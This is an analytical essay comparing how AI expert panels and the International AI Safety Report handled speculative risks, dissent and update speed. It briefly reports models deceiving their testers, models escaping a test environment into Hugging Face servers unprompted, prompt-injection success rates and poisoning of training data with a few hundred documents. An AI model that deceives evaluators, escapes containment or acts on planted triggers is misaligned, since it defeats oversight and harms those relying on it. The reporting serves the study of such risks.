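A critic could object that this reasoning lets speculation into a scientific report. The report includes a scenario with little evidence behind it, then uses the dilemma to explain why the lack of evidence should not reassure anyone. The same argument could justify including almost any imagined disaster. The report's roughly one hundred named experts and government backing also give credibility to whatever it covers, so officials may mistake a hypothetical scenario for a finding.

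Leaving a scenario out of an assessment also involves a judgement about its likelihood. When the 2009 panelists called radical outcomes unlikely, they were making a forecast, and they published hardly any support for it. The International AI Safety Report calls loss of control hypothetical, reports that some experts find it implausible, and lists the missing evidence. An official who hears about the scenario elsewhere can use the report to see how strong the evidence is.

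This reply works fairly well for capabilities, because researchers can test whether a model can deceive people or copy itself, and can publish results that count against the theory. It works less well for the later steps, because researchers can test much less about what a far more capable system would do or how a loss of control would lead to extinction. If every failed attempt counted as an early sign and every safe result as possible deception, nothing could refute the theory. The published accounts mostly avoid this by reporting the limitations of the experiments.

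The reply also doesn't explain how plausible a scenario must be to deserve a section, and neither do the report's six indicators of quality, which apply to sources. A reasonable rule would be to include a scenario only if researchers have described a mechanism, tested at least one step of it, and can say what result would make them less worried. Active loss of control would qualify, since researchers have tested several of the relevant capabilities and a long record of failed attempts would count against the theory.

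### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects, along with the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. They added a section on human autonomy, including the effects of AI companions and of relying too much on AI advice.

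The 2009 subgroup wanted to shift attention from radical outcomes to shorter-term challenges, and the panel chose better privacy as one of the shorter-term subjects. The 2026 International AI Safety Report moved in the opposite direction, keeping loss of control and dropping privacy.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the change. They think the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review should be most useful there. The Bletchley Declaration, which led to the report, had also emphasised risks at the frontier of AI, although it recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The writers also wanted to complement other assessments, including the new United Nations panel's work, so that fewer experts would review the same research twice.

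These are good reasons. A report on every effect of AI would be too long for most officials to read, and specialists in privacy or copyright law may review those subjects better. The narrower scope also leaves more room for questions that few other bodies cover in depth, such as whether tests of dangerous capabilities can be trusted.

But the boundary is not very clear. The 2026 edition still covers scams and fake intimate images, which are well documented, so thin evidence can't be the only test for inclusion. Some of the dropped risks also arise at the frontier. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found that training and running AI models was rapidly increasing energy and water use, with no clear sign of slowing. It also reported new and subtler forms of bias, and found no combination of techniques that could fully prevent bias.

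The change may affect some countries more than others. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Bengio had promised in 2024 that the next report would cover the research divide and the environment in more detail. The 2025 edition had a section on each, and the one on the research divide examined unequal access to these resources. The 2026 edition dropped both sections.

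For about five months after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, officials who relied on it had no update to its work on bias or privacy, and no United Nations assessment to use instead. They could still consult the 2025 edition, but its evidence was more than a year old.

The narrower scope could also mislead readers about priorities. A minister may assume that the risks in the report are the most important ones and that bias was dropped because it had become less serious. Bengio and colleagues reduce this danger by listing the dropped subjects in a note, but readers could overlook it. A page near the front that briefly summarizes each dropped risk and cites the best recent review of it would be harder to miss and take little extra work.

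## How disagreement was recorded

These scientists disagreed about loss of control and other subjects, and the organisers of each project had to decide how much of the disagreement to print. In 2009 the chairs summarised the panel's general mood. The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference published only the statements that passed a vote. The International AI Safety Report describes rival positions, and under its rules government nominees can also have their own objections printed. In 2025 AAAI surveyed its community and published the percentages.

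### The mood of the 2009 panel

Horvitz and Selman describe opinion on their panel with phrases such as "overall skeptical", "a shared sense" and "some panelists". They give no counts, and the only panelists they name are themselves. On a panel of 25, "overall skeptical" could mean 24 sceptics and one dissenter, or 15 sceptics and ten dissenters. A government might reasonably ignore one dissenter, but it would have been newsworthy if ten leading researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously.

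The 2009 AAAI panel's report uses the phrase "some panelists" twice, for those who wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and for those who thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. These could be the same people, or they could be opponents, with one side wanting to study the idea and the other thinking the public was already too excited about it.

It is also unclear how many panelists supported the panel's best-known recommendation, which was to inform people that radical outcomes were unlikely. The chairs attribute it to "the group", but the same passage also mentions "the focus group" and "the panel of experts". They most likely meant the subgroup on pace and control. If so, the members of the other two subgroups may never have endorsed it.

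This kind of summary lets panelists speak freely and change their minds, because nobody will quote them, and it lets the chairs keep the report short. But readers have to trust the chairs to describe opinions that the chairs themselves may not share. Horvitz and Selman did not print a dissenting note or describe a way for a panelist to add one.

### The 90% threshold at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 conference to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". A vote with a high threshold suits that purpose because it removes ideas that are not widely shared. All 23 principles received at least 90% support, but the institute does not give the exact level for any of them or list the candidates that failed.

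Suppose that 100 experts vote on two principles, and a principle needs 90 votes to be published. If 90 support the first and 89 support the second, only the first is published, and it looks the same on the list as a principle that all 100 supported. The public never learns that 89 experts backed the second.

The threshold also gives a minority of 11 a veto but leaves a minority of ten with no effect on the published text. The list gives no sign that ten people did not support the first principle. It also does not record the 11 who did not support the second, although they kept that principle off the list when 89 others supported it.

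The 90% threshold also applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't show how many people supported the whole list. With 100 voters, each of the 23 principles could have had ten people who did not support it, or 230 refusals in total. Spread evenly, that is at least two per voter, so the published figure is consistent with nobody supporting all 23. The real vote was probably much less extreme, since people who like one of these principles tend to like the others.

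A high threshold also favours wording that people can interpret in different ways. Under the principle on capability caution, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The institute published comments on it from two researchers who had signed the list. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposes unjustified assumptions. But he was bothered by what he saw as an implicit claim that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, by contrast, liked the principle because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that.

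Their two signatures look identical. Readers can learn more about the disagreement from Weld's reservation than from the 90% figure, and the institute deserves credit for printing it.

The proposed statements that failed to win agreement would probably have been more useful to a government than those that succeeded, because they show where experts are divided. Organisers can publish both. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should behave. They found overwhelming support for many practices, such as assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models. They also published the complete results, so readers can see which statements had less support.

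### Rival positions and the reasons for them

The UK government's 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report require Bengio's writers to state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and present the debate objectively. The Asilomar organisers, by contrast, had left contested statements out.

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, for example, described two views on whether general-purpose AI can ever be completely fair. Some researchers doubt it, pointing to mathematical results that suggest no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once under reasonable assumptions. Others accept that there are theoretical limits but think practical solutions are possible, pointing to experiments in which developers reduced disparities between groups without losing much accuracy. The report cited work on both sides but did not give the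 number of researchers who held each view.

Counting the experts on each side would have added little here, because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on how many people accept it. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, one about perfect fairness and the other about how much fairer a system can become in practice, so both could be largely right. An expert vote on whether AI can be fair would have made two fairly compatible positions look like opposing camps.

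Reasons are less decisive for forecasts. No theorem or experiment settles how likely a loss of control is, so readers have to rely much more on expert judgement. This makes it important to know whether half the field holds a position or only a handful of people do.

### Objections from the Expert Advisory Panel

The International AI Safety Report can record objections to its own text. If members of the Expert Advisory Panel cannot reach consensus at their meetings, the Chair decides, and the panel then receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot block the text. At Asilomar, a little over 10% of the participants could block a principle but could not explain why in print. The report's procedure seems better for an evidence synthesis because readers get both the finding and the objection.

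The procedure covers only the panel's members, so a writer or senior adviser who loses an argument has no right to a footnote. The rules also do not specify who words the objection, how long it can be, or whether the writers have to reply.

The interim edition of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the general tone was too negative. He accepted that the writers had said the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought the language could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

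In his second entry, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, affects education, democratic processes and the spread of information. He wanted this to include regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks, along with technical solutions. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

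Neither entry disputes a scientific finding. Yet the contributors wrote in the conclusion that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks. The printed objections therefore covered only a small part of the disagreement. Other members may have been satisfied with how the main text described the debates. Some may have been reluctant to object in public, since each objector's country appears beside the name. An official might also have needed a ministry's permission.

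The complaint about tone is still valuable, because a survey or a vote on individual findings would be unlikely to reveal it. Readers can also check it against the conclusion, which lists benefits in education, medicine and research before the dangers and states that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The conclusion also names large-scale unemployment, terrorism and loss of control as the worst outcomes, and ends by stating that the stakes are high. Whether this is excessively negative depends mostly on how likely the reader thinks those outcomes are.

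The contents pages of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions do not list a page of differing views, but this does not prove that everyone agreed. The rules allow objections in footnotes, which a contents page would not list, and members can keep their objections to themselves. Members may not have had the right to record an objection in the 2026 edition, because the 2024 rules covered only the first two editions. The rules do not require the Chair to explain why there are no objections, though a sentence such as "No member asked for a differing view to be noted" would be enough.

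The American refusal to sign the 2026 edition is probably the most important disagreement in the report's history, but readers can learn less from it than from Seoighe's two short entries because it came with no printed objection.

### AAAI's 2025 panel and survey

AAAI organised another presidential panel about 16 years after the first. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, invited 24 experienced AI researchers to join her, which made 25 members, the same number as in 2009. At least five of them, including Horvitz and Selman, had been on the earlier panel. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), and produced a chapter on each of 17 topics.

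Rossi also wanted the opinion of the whole AAAI community, so the association ran a survey, which 475 people answered. About 20% were students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were from North America, as AAAI (2025) reported. Most of the chapters available to read end with a page on what the respondents thought, and the results show how much the level of agreement varies from one question to another:

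| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| The current perception of AI capabilities matches reality | 79% disagreed |
| A lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is impeding research | 75% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| Trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined | 59% agreed |
| Organisations will be reluctant to deploy AI without more compelling evaluation | 58% agreed, about 17% disagreed |

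In the most widely reported result, 76% of respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI (TechSpot, *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*). Respondents also prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, by 77% to 23%. These answers are at least 18 months old, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

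The chapter on ethics and safety states that "most" respondents, 55.63%, wanted researchers who focus on immediate harms and those who focus on long-term risks to coordinate better. Without the figure, a reader could easily have taken "most" to mean 90%. Numbers like these would have made the 2009 report much more informative.

The survey's respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so each percentage describes a self-selected part of the 475. About 171 people (36%) answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025), the chapter on exaggerated claims about AI. The 79% of them who thought perceptions were wrong amount to about 135 people, or 28% of the full sample. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose questions about hype. Brooks warns readers about this bias, but a headline about what "AI researchers" think will usually leave the warning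 out.

Other chapters are less helpful. The one on ethics and safety gives percentages to two decimal places but not the number of people who answered. Most of its figures fit a total of 160, about a third of the sample. There is also at least one arithmetic error. Brooks reports that 59% wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%.

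The survey shows where the panel and the community disagreed. In the chapter on reasoning, the panelists stress methods that guarantee a correct conclusion, but only 37.4% of respondents thought that a process needed such a guarantee to count as reasoning. The panelists took this as a sign that researchers should do more to communicate the importance of formal methods. Because AAAI printed the figure, readers can weigh that interpretation against another possible explanation, that the respondents had a different idea of what reasoning is.

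A percentage can also combine people with very different views. TechSpot reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled. But RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. The 70% could therefore include both people who see no danger in AGI and people who think it is extremely dangerous but that a ban would fail.

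AAAI's panelists also had some room to disagree, because each chapter has its own named chairs. Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, quote Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "We should have to expect the machines to take control." Brooks's chapter describes how often people have exaggerated what AI can do. These positions are compatible, since AI could be overrated today and dangerous later, but a single summary of the panel's mood would probably have lost the difference in emphasis. Members of the report team have since begun to discuss chapters in public, and the first video was about AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

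### Ranges of opinion without numbers

The International AI Safety Report mostly describes a range of expert opinion without giving the number of experts who hold each view. This omission can give a minority view too much or too little weight, and readers usually can't tell which.

The January 2025 edition's description of three positions on loss of control would be accurate for very different distributions of expert opinion. If 5% of experts thought loss of control implausible, 5% thought it likely and 90% were in between, a reader who gave the three positions equal weight would overestimate each of the small groups more than sixfold. If the shares were 45%, 45% and 10%, the same reader would underestimate the first two groups and miss that the field was split into opposing camps.

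The writers also have to decide which positions to mention. A view held by 3% of experts might get its own clause because its supporters are famous, or be left out because nobody in the writing group holds it. Neither the 2024 rules nor the report's indicators of quality set a minimum level of support for including a view.

There are good arguments against relying on counts. There is no official list of AI experts, so the result depends on whom researchers ask, and a sample that is two thirds academic may not reflect opinion inside the companies that build the leading models. A few specialists may know more about a question than hundreds of people who work on something else. Small minorities are sometimes right, but officials may dismiss a view once they learn that only 5% of experts hold it.

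These seem to be reasons to print numbers alongside the arguments and describe the sample, but not to omit the numbers. Without them, readers will still guess how common each view is, probably badly. The writers can cite other people's surveys, some of which have had more than 2,000 respondents. Where no suitable survey exists, they could say so.

It would also help to give writers and senior advisers the same right to print objections that government nominees have. Several of them have argued in public about how much evidence governments should wait for and whether anyone can put a probability on an AI catastrophe. Readers currently have to look up these contributors' other work to learn what they disagree about.

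## How quickly findings were updated

A report that describes evidence and disagreement fairly can still mislead someone who reads it a year later. Its writers stop considering new evidence at a cut-off date, weeks or months before publication. From then on, the report becomes more out of date until the next one replaces it.

### Schedules since 2009

The 2009 panel met in February, and Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August. The final version probably never appeared, since Horvitz's 2014 account of the panel described its three groups, its task and the Asilomar meeting but mentioned no final report. He thought many of the panel's topics would be hard to deal with in a single setting, which was one reason he proposed a study lasting a century.

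The Asilomar principles of 2017 have no revision date. This matters less for rules of conduct than for findings, since the advice to plan for catastrophic risks still applies after a company releases a new model. But the list also includes the claim that experts have no consensus about the upper limits of AI, and readers can't tell whether the participants would still agree with it.

AI100 returns to its standing questions every five years. A panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published its third report on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT about 14 months after the 2021 report, so readers waited almost four years for AI100's assessment of it.

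A long interval makes it easier to check old forecasts. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers the study, a talk on the new report ends with a look back at the 2021 panel's predictions and at why people in the field underestimated how far they could get by training larger models on more data. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main points that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years could be just as surprising. If that is right, the 2026 report will probably be badly out of date well before 2031.

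AI100 has two ways to fill the gap between its regular studies. One is the special studies that the Standing Committee can call under Horvitz's 2014 plan. The other is the AI Index, a collection of data on AI that began within AI100 and is now independent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the Index's ninth edition.

The International AI Safety Report has a much faster schedule, though an uneven one:

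| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – |
| First full edition | January 29, 2025 | About 8 months |
| Key Update on capabilities and risks | October 15, 2025 | 259 days |
| Key Update on safeguards and risk management | November 25, 2025 | 41 days |
| Second full edition | February 3, 2026 | 70 days |

Three of the five publications came out within 16 weeks of each other, after more than eight months without any. The planning phase for the 2026 edition, which ran from February to July 2025 according to Bengio and colleagues, probably explains much of the gap.

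### The o3 results

Writing for the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on December 5, 2024, 55 days before publication. OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model later that month, so the edition's most recent evidence on capabilities was out of date less than four weeks after the cut-off.

Bengio added a two-page Chair's note near the front of the *International AI Safety Report* instead of revising the text. The note included a chart of notable models' scores since June 2023 on four tests, which covered advanced mathematics, abstract reasoning, a mathematics competition for elite students, and real-world software engineering. The AI model o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the hardest tests in the field.

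Bengio also pointed out that o3 got these results by using more computing power on each problem, an approach called inference scaling. This usually makes a model more expensive to use, but he noted that researchers were bringing the cost down, and gave the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He must therefore have been working on the note within a month of publication.

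Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, concluded from the results of OpenAI's o3 model that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He thought the results could affect the risks of cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, as well as jobs and energy use, but that o3 could also help people defend themselves. There was not yet evidence to confirm or rule out a major new risk.

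Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the contributors wrote their risk assessments. He couldn't tell them how much to adjust each assessment, because nobody knew. An official who went straight to the section on cyberattacks would read an analysis from before o3 and miss his warning, which was some 60 pages earlier.

Adding the note was still a good decision. Rewriting and reviewing every affected section could easily have delayed the report until after the Paris summit in February, and leaving the results out would have made it look out of date when it was published. A short warning under one person's name took little time, and readers could see it was separate from the main text.

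### What the Key Updates covered

In his note, Bengio wrote that researchers' urgent priority in the coming weeks and months was to study what trends like o3's meant for safety and security. In October, the UK government published the report's first Key Update, which covers the capabilities of general-purpose AI and the risks for which there was substantial new evidence.

The October Update confirmed that inference scaling mattered. Much of the recent progress had come from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power to answer each question. For example:

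- Several models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems.
- The best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions, as of August 2025. Models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%.
- The best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with about 40% in late 2024.

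These scores may be inflated because models could have seen some of the test questions in training. One analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' answers and SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. On a coding test designed to avoid this problem, the top model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

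The October Update also reported new evidence on oversight. A few laboratory studies had found models that recognised they were being tested and misled the people testing them. Policymakers could read this almost four months before the 2026 edition covered it.

The second Key Update, which the Australian government dates to November 25, covers ways to make AI systems safer and manage their risks. Developers reported that their models had become somewhat better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. But attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In another study, researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

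The November Update sped up reporting much less. The 2026 edition appeared only ten weeks later and considered evidence up to the end of November, five days after the Update came out. Both reported some of the same findings, including that 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

Both Updates were much narrower than the January 2025 edition. Neither has a highlight on privacy, copyright, bias or the environment, which each had a section in that edition, so an official working on copyright, for example, gained nothing from the faster schedule. The November Update also left out societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and deferred it to 2026.

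### Who reviewed the Key Updates

The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both Key Updates, and both credit the 23 senior advisers. However, the Updates name fewer outside reviewers than the 2026 edition. The October Update names five people who gave comments and the November Update names three, and neither lists reviewers from companies or civil society. The 2026 edition lists both of those groups, along with about 70 informal reviewers.

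Some of these organisations may have contributed anyway. The Australian government's pages about the October and November Updates both name four Australian contributors from civil society and industry: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. All four reviewed the 2026 edition, so the government may simply have listed the country's contributors to the whole series. If they did comment on the Updates, the credits should have included them.

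All eight people thanked in the Updates are also listed as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the Updates may have served partly as early drafts of it. That would have allowed more review without delaying either publication.

### What a delay costs

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how far a capability might move while a report stays the same. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the delay by a factor of

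2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by about 40% during a 55-day delay before publication (2^(55/122) ≈ 1.4). The evidence in the January 2025 edition was 425 days old when the 2026 edition replaced it. At the same rate, task length would have doubled almost three and a half times over that period, growing about 11-fold.

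The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The UN panel's preliminary report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for task complexity, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026).

| Delay | Days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition: cut-off to publication | 55 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
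| 2026 edition: cut-off to publication | 65 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| December 2024 cut-off to the October Update | 314 | 6 | 2.8 |
| December 2024 cut-off to the 2026 edition | 425 | 11 | 4 |

For a study published every five years, the factor would be about 380 even with the slower doubling time. That number is only illustrative, because few trends stay steady for so long.

These factors are illustrative and do not measure risk. An AI system that can work on tasks 11 times as long is not 11 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who uses the system, what it can access, and how good the safeguards are, and the safeguards also changed during 2025. The October Update, for example, reported that the length of coding tasks leading systems could complete had grown more than sixfold in a year, while headline figures for jobs and wages had hardly changed.

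The formula also assumes smooth growth, although progress often comes in jumps when companies announce new models. A 55-day delay might leave out almost nothing in a quiet period, but in December 2024 it meant missing o3.

### Half an hour or two hours

We can check whether four to seven months is a reasonable range against the series' own figures on task length. The October Update reports that the length of tasks that leading systems complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need, had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The 2026 edition reports that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

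| | A year earlier | Latest figure | Growth in a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October Update, 50% success | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours | More than 6.7 times | Less than 4.4 months |
| 2026 edition, "reliably" | Under 10 minutes | About half an hour | More than about 3 times | Less than about 7.6 months |

The implied doubling times are close to the two ends of the range. The four-month estimate therefore fits the October figures fairly well, but may be too fast for the length of task that systems can complete reliably. On that measure, an official who relied on the January 2025 edition a year later would have underestimated AI agents by a factor of at least about three, though probably not 11.

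The reported task length fell from over two hours in October to about half an hour in February, presumably because the February figure requires a higher success rate. A system that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter ones. The summary of the 2026 edition doesn't give a percentage for "reliably", so someone who read both publications might wrongly think AI had become much worse.

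The half-hour figure was also going out of date when it appeared. If the evidence behind it was current at the end of November 2025, the range of doubling times implies about 37 to 43 minutes by the day of publication, and about 100 to 240 minutes by the end of November 2026. These are projections, and a fair test would need the same kind of tasks and the same success rate. But they suggest that an official who quoted "half an hour" in late 2026 would probably be too low by a factor of at least three.

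### After February 2026

The International AI Safety Report seems to have published nothing new between its second full edition in February 2026 and the start of December, a gap of about ten months and the longest since the series began. By then, its latest evidence was a year old. A capability that doubles every four months would have grown eightfold in that year.

In July of that year, Infobae reports, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, without being told to, got out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models. A Key Update would be useful for an event like this, because the 2026 edition bases its description of AI systems that evade oversight mostly on laboratory experiments.

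In the meantime, AI100's five-yearly report had become the more current of the two. Its panel used employment figures up to June 2026, less than five months before publication. In those figures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work. The panel also cited research that found no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, and a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report reports only "some signs" of falling demand for early-career workers.

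It is not clear why the Key Updates stopped. Some of the effort may have moved to the UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs and which issued a short thematic brief on November 22, according to Xinhua's *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026). The writers may also be saving their work for a third full edition. But when Bengio argued for the Updates in October 2025, he said that AI moves too fast for one publication a year, and this applies at least as well to 2026.

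### Speed against review

Faster publication means relying more on single recent studies. The October Update, for example, cites one study for the claim that AI-generated code runs at least three times slower than human-written solutions, and another for the claim that it is harder to maintain. Outside reviewers often know of a study that found the opposite. A mistake in a report backed by some 30 governments can also last a long time, because officials copy it into their own documents.

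Findings went stale in 2025 mostly because readers had to wait for the next full edition, not because of careful review. The January 2025 edition came out 55 days after its December 2024 cut-off, and the 2026 edition followed 370 days later. Cutting the final checks would have saved little time and probably let through more errors.

Spacing two Updates evenly between the full editions would have helped more, with a publication about every four months. If both had covered capabilities, with the same 55 days between cut-off and publication, the evidence would never have been more than about 180 days old. The factor would have stayed below three, whereas it reached six just before the October Update. This would have required no extra publications, but the writers would have had to start work during the planning phase.

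Some subjects don't need this schedule. Evidence on jobs changed slowly enough between October 2025 and November 2026 that a yearly review would have covered the changes. Capabilities, cyberattacks and the reliability of safety tests change faster, and a narrow Update on these probably needs only a few well-chosen outside reviewers. They should include some from civil society, who may notice harms that technical specialists overlook.

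Sudden events are harder to plan for, but the o3 note is a reasonable model for responding to them. The Chair could issue a signed note of a page or two within weeks, clearly separate from the reviewed text. The next Update could then confirm or correct the note.

The International AI Safety Report could also print a date and a success rate beside each capability figure, which would make old editions safer to use. An entry such as "about half an hour, at 80% success, as of November 2025" would add one line, and an official who read it a year later would know to look for a newer figure.

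## Which changes were reactions to earlier blind spots

Horvitz and Selman cited nothing in 2009, while the January 2025 International AI Safety Report has more than 1,300 references. The later writers may have been correcting that omission, or they may have had other reasons, such as a government that wanted references. Their reason matters for future assessments, because organisers who have studied earlier failures will probably try not to repeat them, while an improvement made for unrelated reasons could easily disappear when circumstances change.

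A change of method counts as a reaction only if it meets three conditions:

1. The later authors knew the earlier effort.
2. They named a defect in it.
3. They changed their own method to cure that defect.

A change doesn't count as a reaction to an earlier blind spot if it merely came later, or if a more immediate cause fully explains it. It also helps to ask whether the later authors would have made the same change if the earlier assessment hadn't had that blind spot.

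The test relies on written statements, so it will miss some real reactions. Many researchers worked on several of these projects, and people rarely criticise themselves or their colleagues in an official report. Three verdicts are therefore more useful than two. A reaction is documented if the organisers' or authors' words meet all three conditions. It is plausible if the change fits a known defect and no rival cause fully explains it, but nobody responsible for the change gave the defect as the reason. Otherwise it is unsupported, meaning there is no good evidence for it, though it may still be true.

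### From a single panel to a century-long study

Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, wrote in his 2014 plan for the One Hundred Year Study that many of the opportunities and concerns the panel had discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He therefore proposed a permanent programme with an archive that would grow over time. This counts as a reaction to an earlier blind spot because he named a limit of a one-year panel and designed the new study to avoid it.

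His criticism was mild, however. He did not object to the panel's narrow membership, its lack of references or its missing final report. He recalled that the participants had been optimistic about AI, and he predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. Grosz and Stone trace the new study to the many positive responses to the 2009 panel. The plan to repeat the project for a hundred years also suggests that its planners did not think the panel had failed.

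Two other features of the plan may also have been reactions to the 2009 panel. Horvitz promised a public archive of "reports, deliberations, and related materials", whereas the panel had left outsiders little more than its chairs' summary. A century-long study needs good records but does not have to publish its deliberations, so this promise was plausibly a reaction. He also chose Stanford partly for its programmes in subjects such as ethics, philosophy, psychology and law. One of the panel's subgroups had discussed the value of involving experts in these subjects, so he was following the panel's advice as much as correcting its membership.

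The plan does not show that Horvitz thought the panel had been wrong about loss of control. He listed it as a topic for study, but he also asked how premature anxiety about it could slow or stop important research. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and thought studies could reduce these anxieties by showing either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make them less likely. This was more open-minded than the panel's advice to reassure the public, but reassurance was still one of the two results he had in mind.

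Progress in AI was another cause. The history in AI100's reports credits both the impact of the Asilomar meeting and important advances that were bringing AI into daily life. The timing fits, since Horvitz took his proposal to Stanford in early 2014, about five years after the meeting. The limits of a one-year panel would have been just as clear in 2010, so something else may have made the idea seem more pressing by 2014.

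The 2016 panel repeated one weakness of the 2009 panel, whose members had mostly dismissed warnings from people outside the field. According to Grosz and Stone, the 2016 panelists deliberately gave little weight to views they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced assessment by people closely involved in the technology. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists five of those 17 panelists among the 2009 participants. Grosz and Stone, who had also both taken part in 2009, wrote in 2018 that a "general purpose AI" capability that developers could add to any device "remains science fiction". Less than six years later, governments had a report on general-purpose AI. This AI is not quite the capability they had in mind, but it is close enough to suggest that a second panel of insiders can share the first one's blind spots.

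### Why researchers had changed their minds by 2015

In slides from about five years after the 2009 panel, Selman, its other chair, described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, as progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear, after more than 50 years of research. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual data. In his view, Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven around blind. Once perception began to work, developers could combine it with decades of existing methods.

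Selman also came close to naming a blind spot. He noted that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers had not predicted that this increase would work so well, and many had moved away from neural networks. A panel of leading researchers was likely to share that mistake. Selman recommended research on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate programs that monitor it. He did not propose that later panels address the mistake by inviting people who worked on unfashionable methods or by checking the field's old forecasts against results.

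The 2015 research agenda easily meets the first condition, since Russell and colleagues cite the 2009 panel and thank four of its members, including both chairs, for feedback. But they don't criticise how the panel worked. They present the agenda as a continuation of the panel's work and say progress in AI made it timely. Much of the agenda carries out research that the panelists had asked for, such as work on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, rather than correcting a defect in the panel's work. The criticism that Russell and colleagues do answer came from people who had called such concerns "anti-AI", a label they vigorously reject.

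Selman's slides also help explain why the next efforts produced a research agenda and a list of principles instead of restrictions. He saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists who met in 1975 faced immediate risks from particular experiments, and could greatly reduce those risks with physical containment and a ban on some of the work. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition. People who cannot agree on restrictions may still agree on research topics or general principles.

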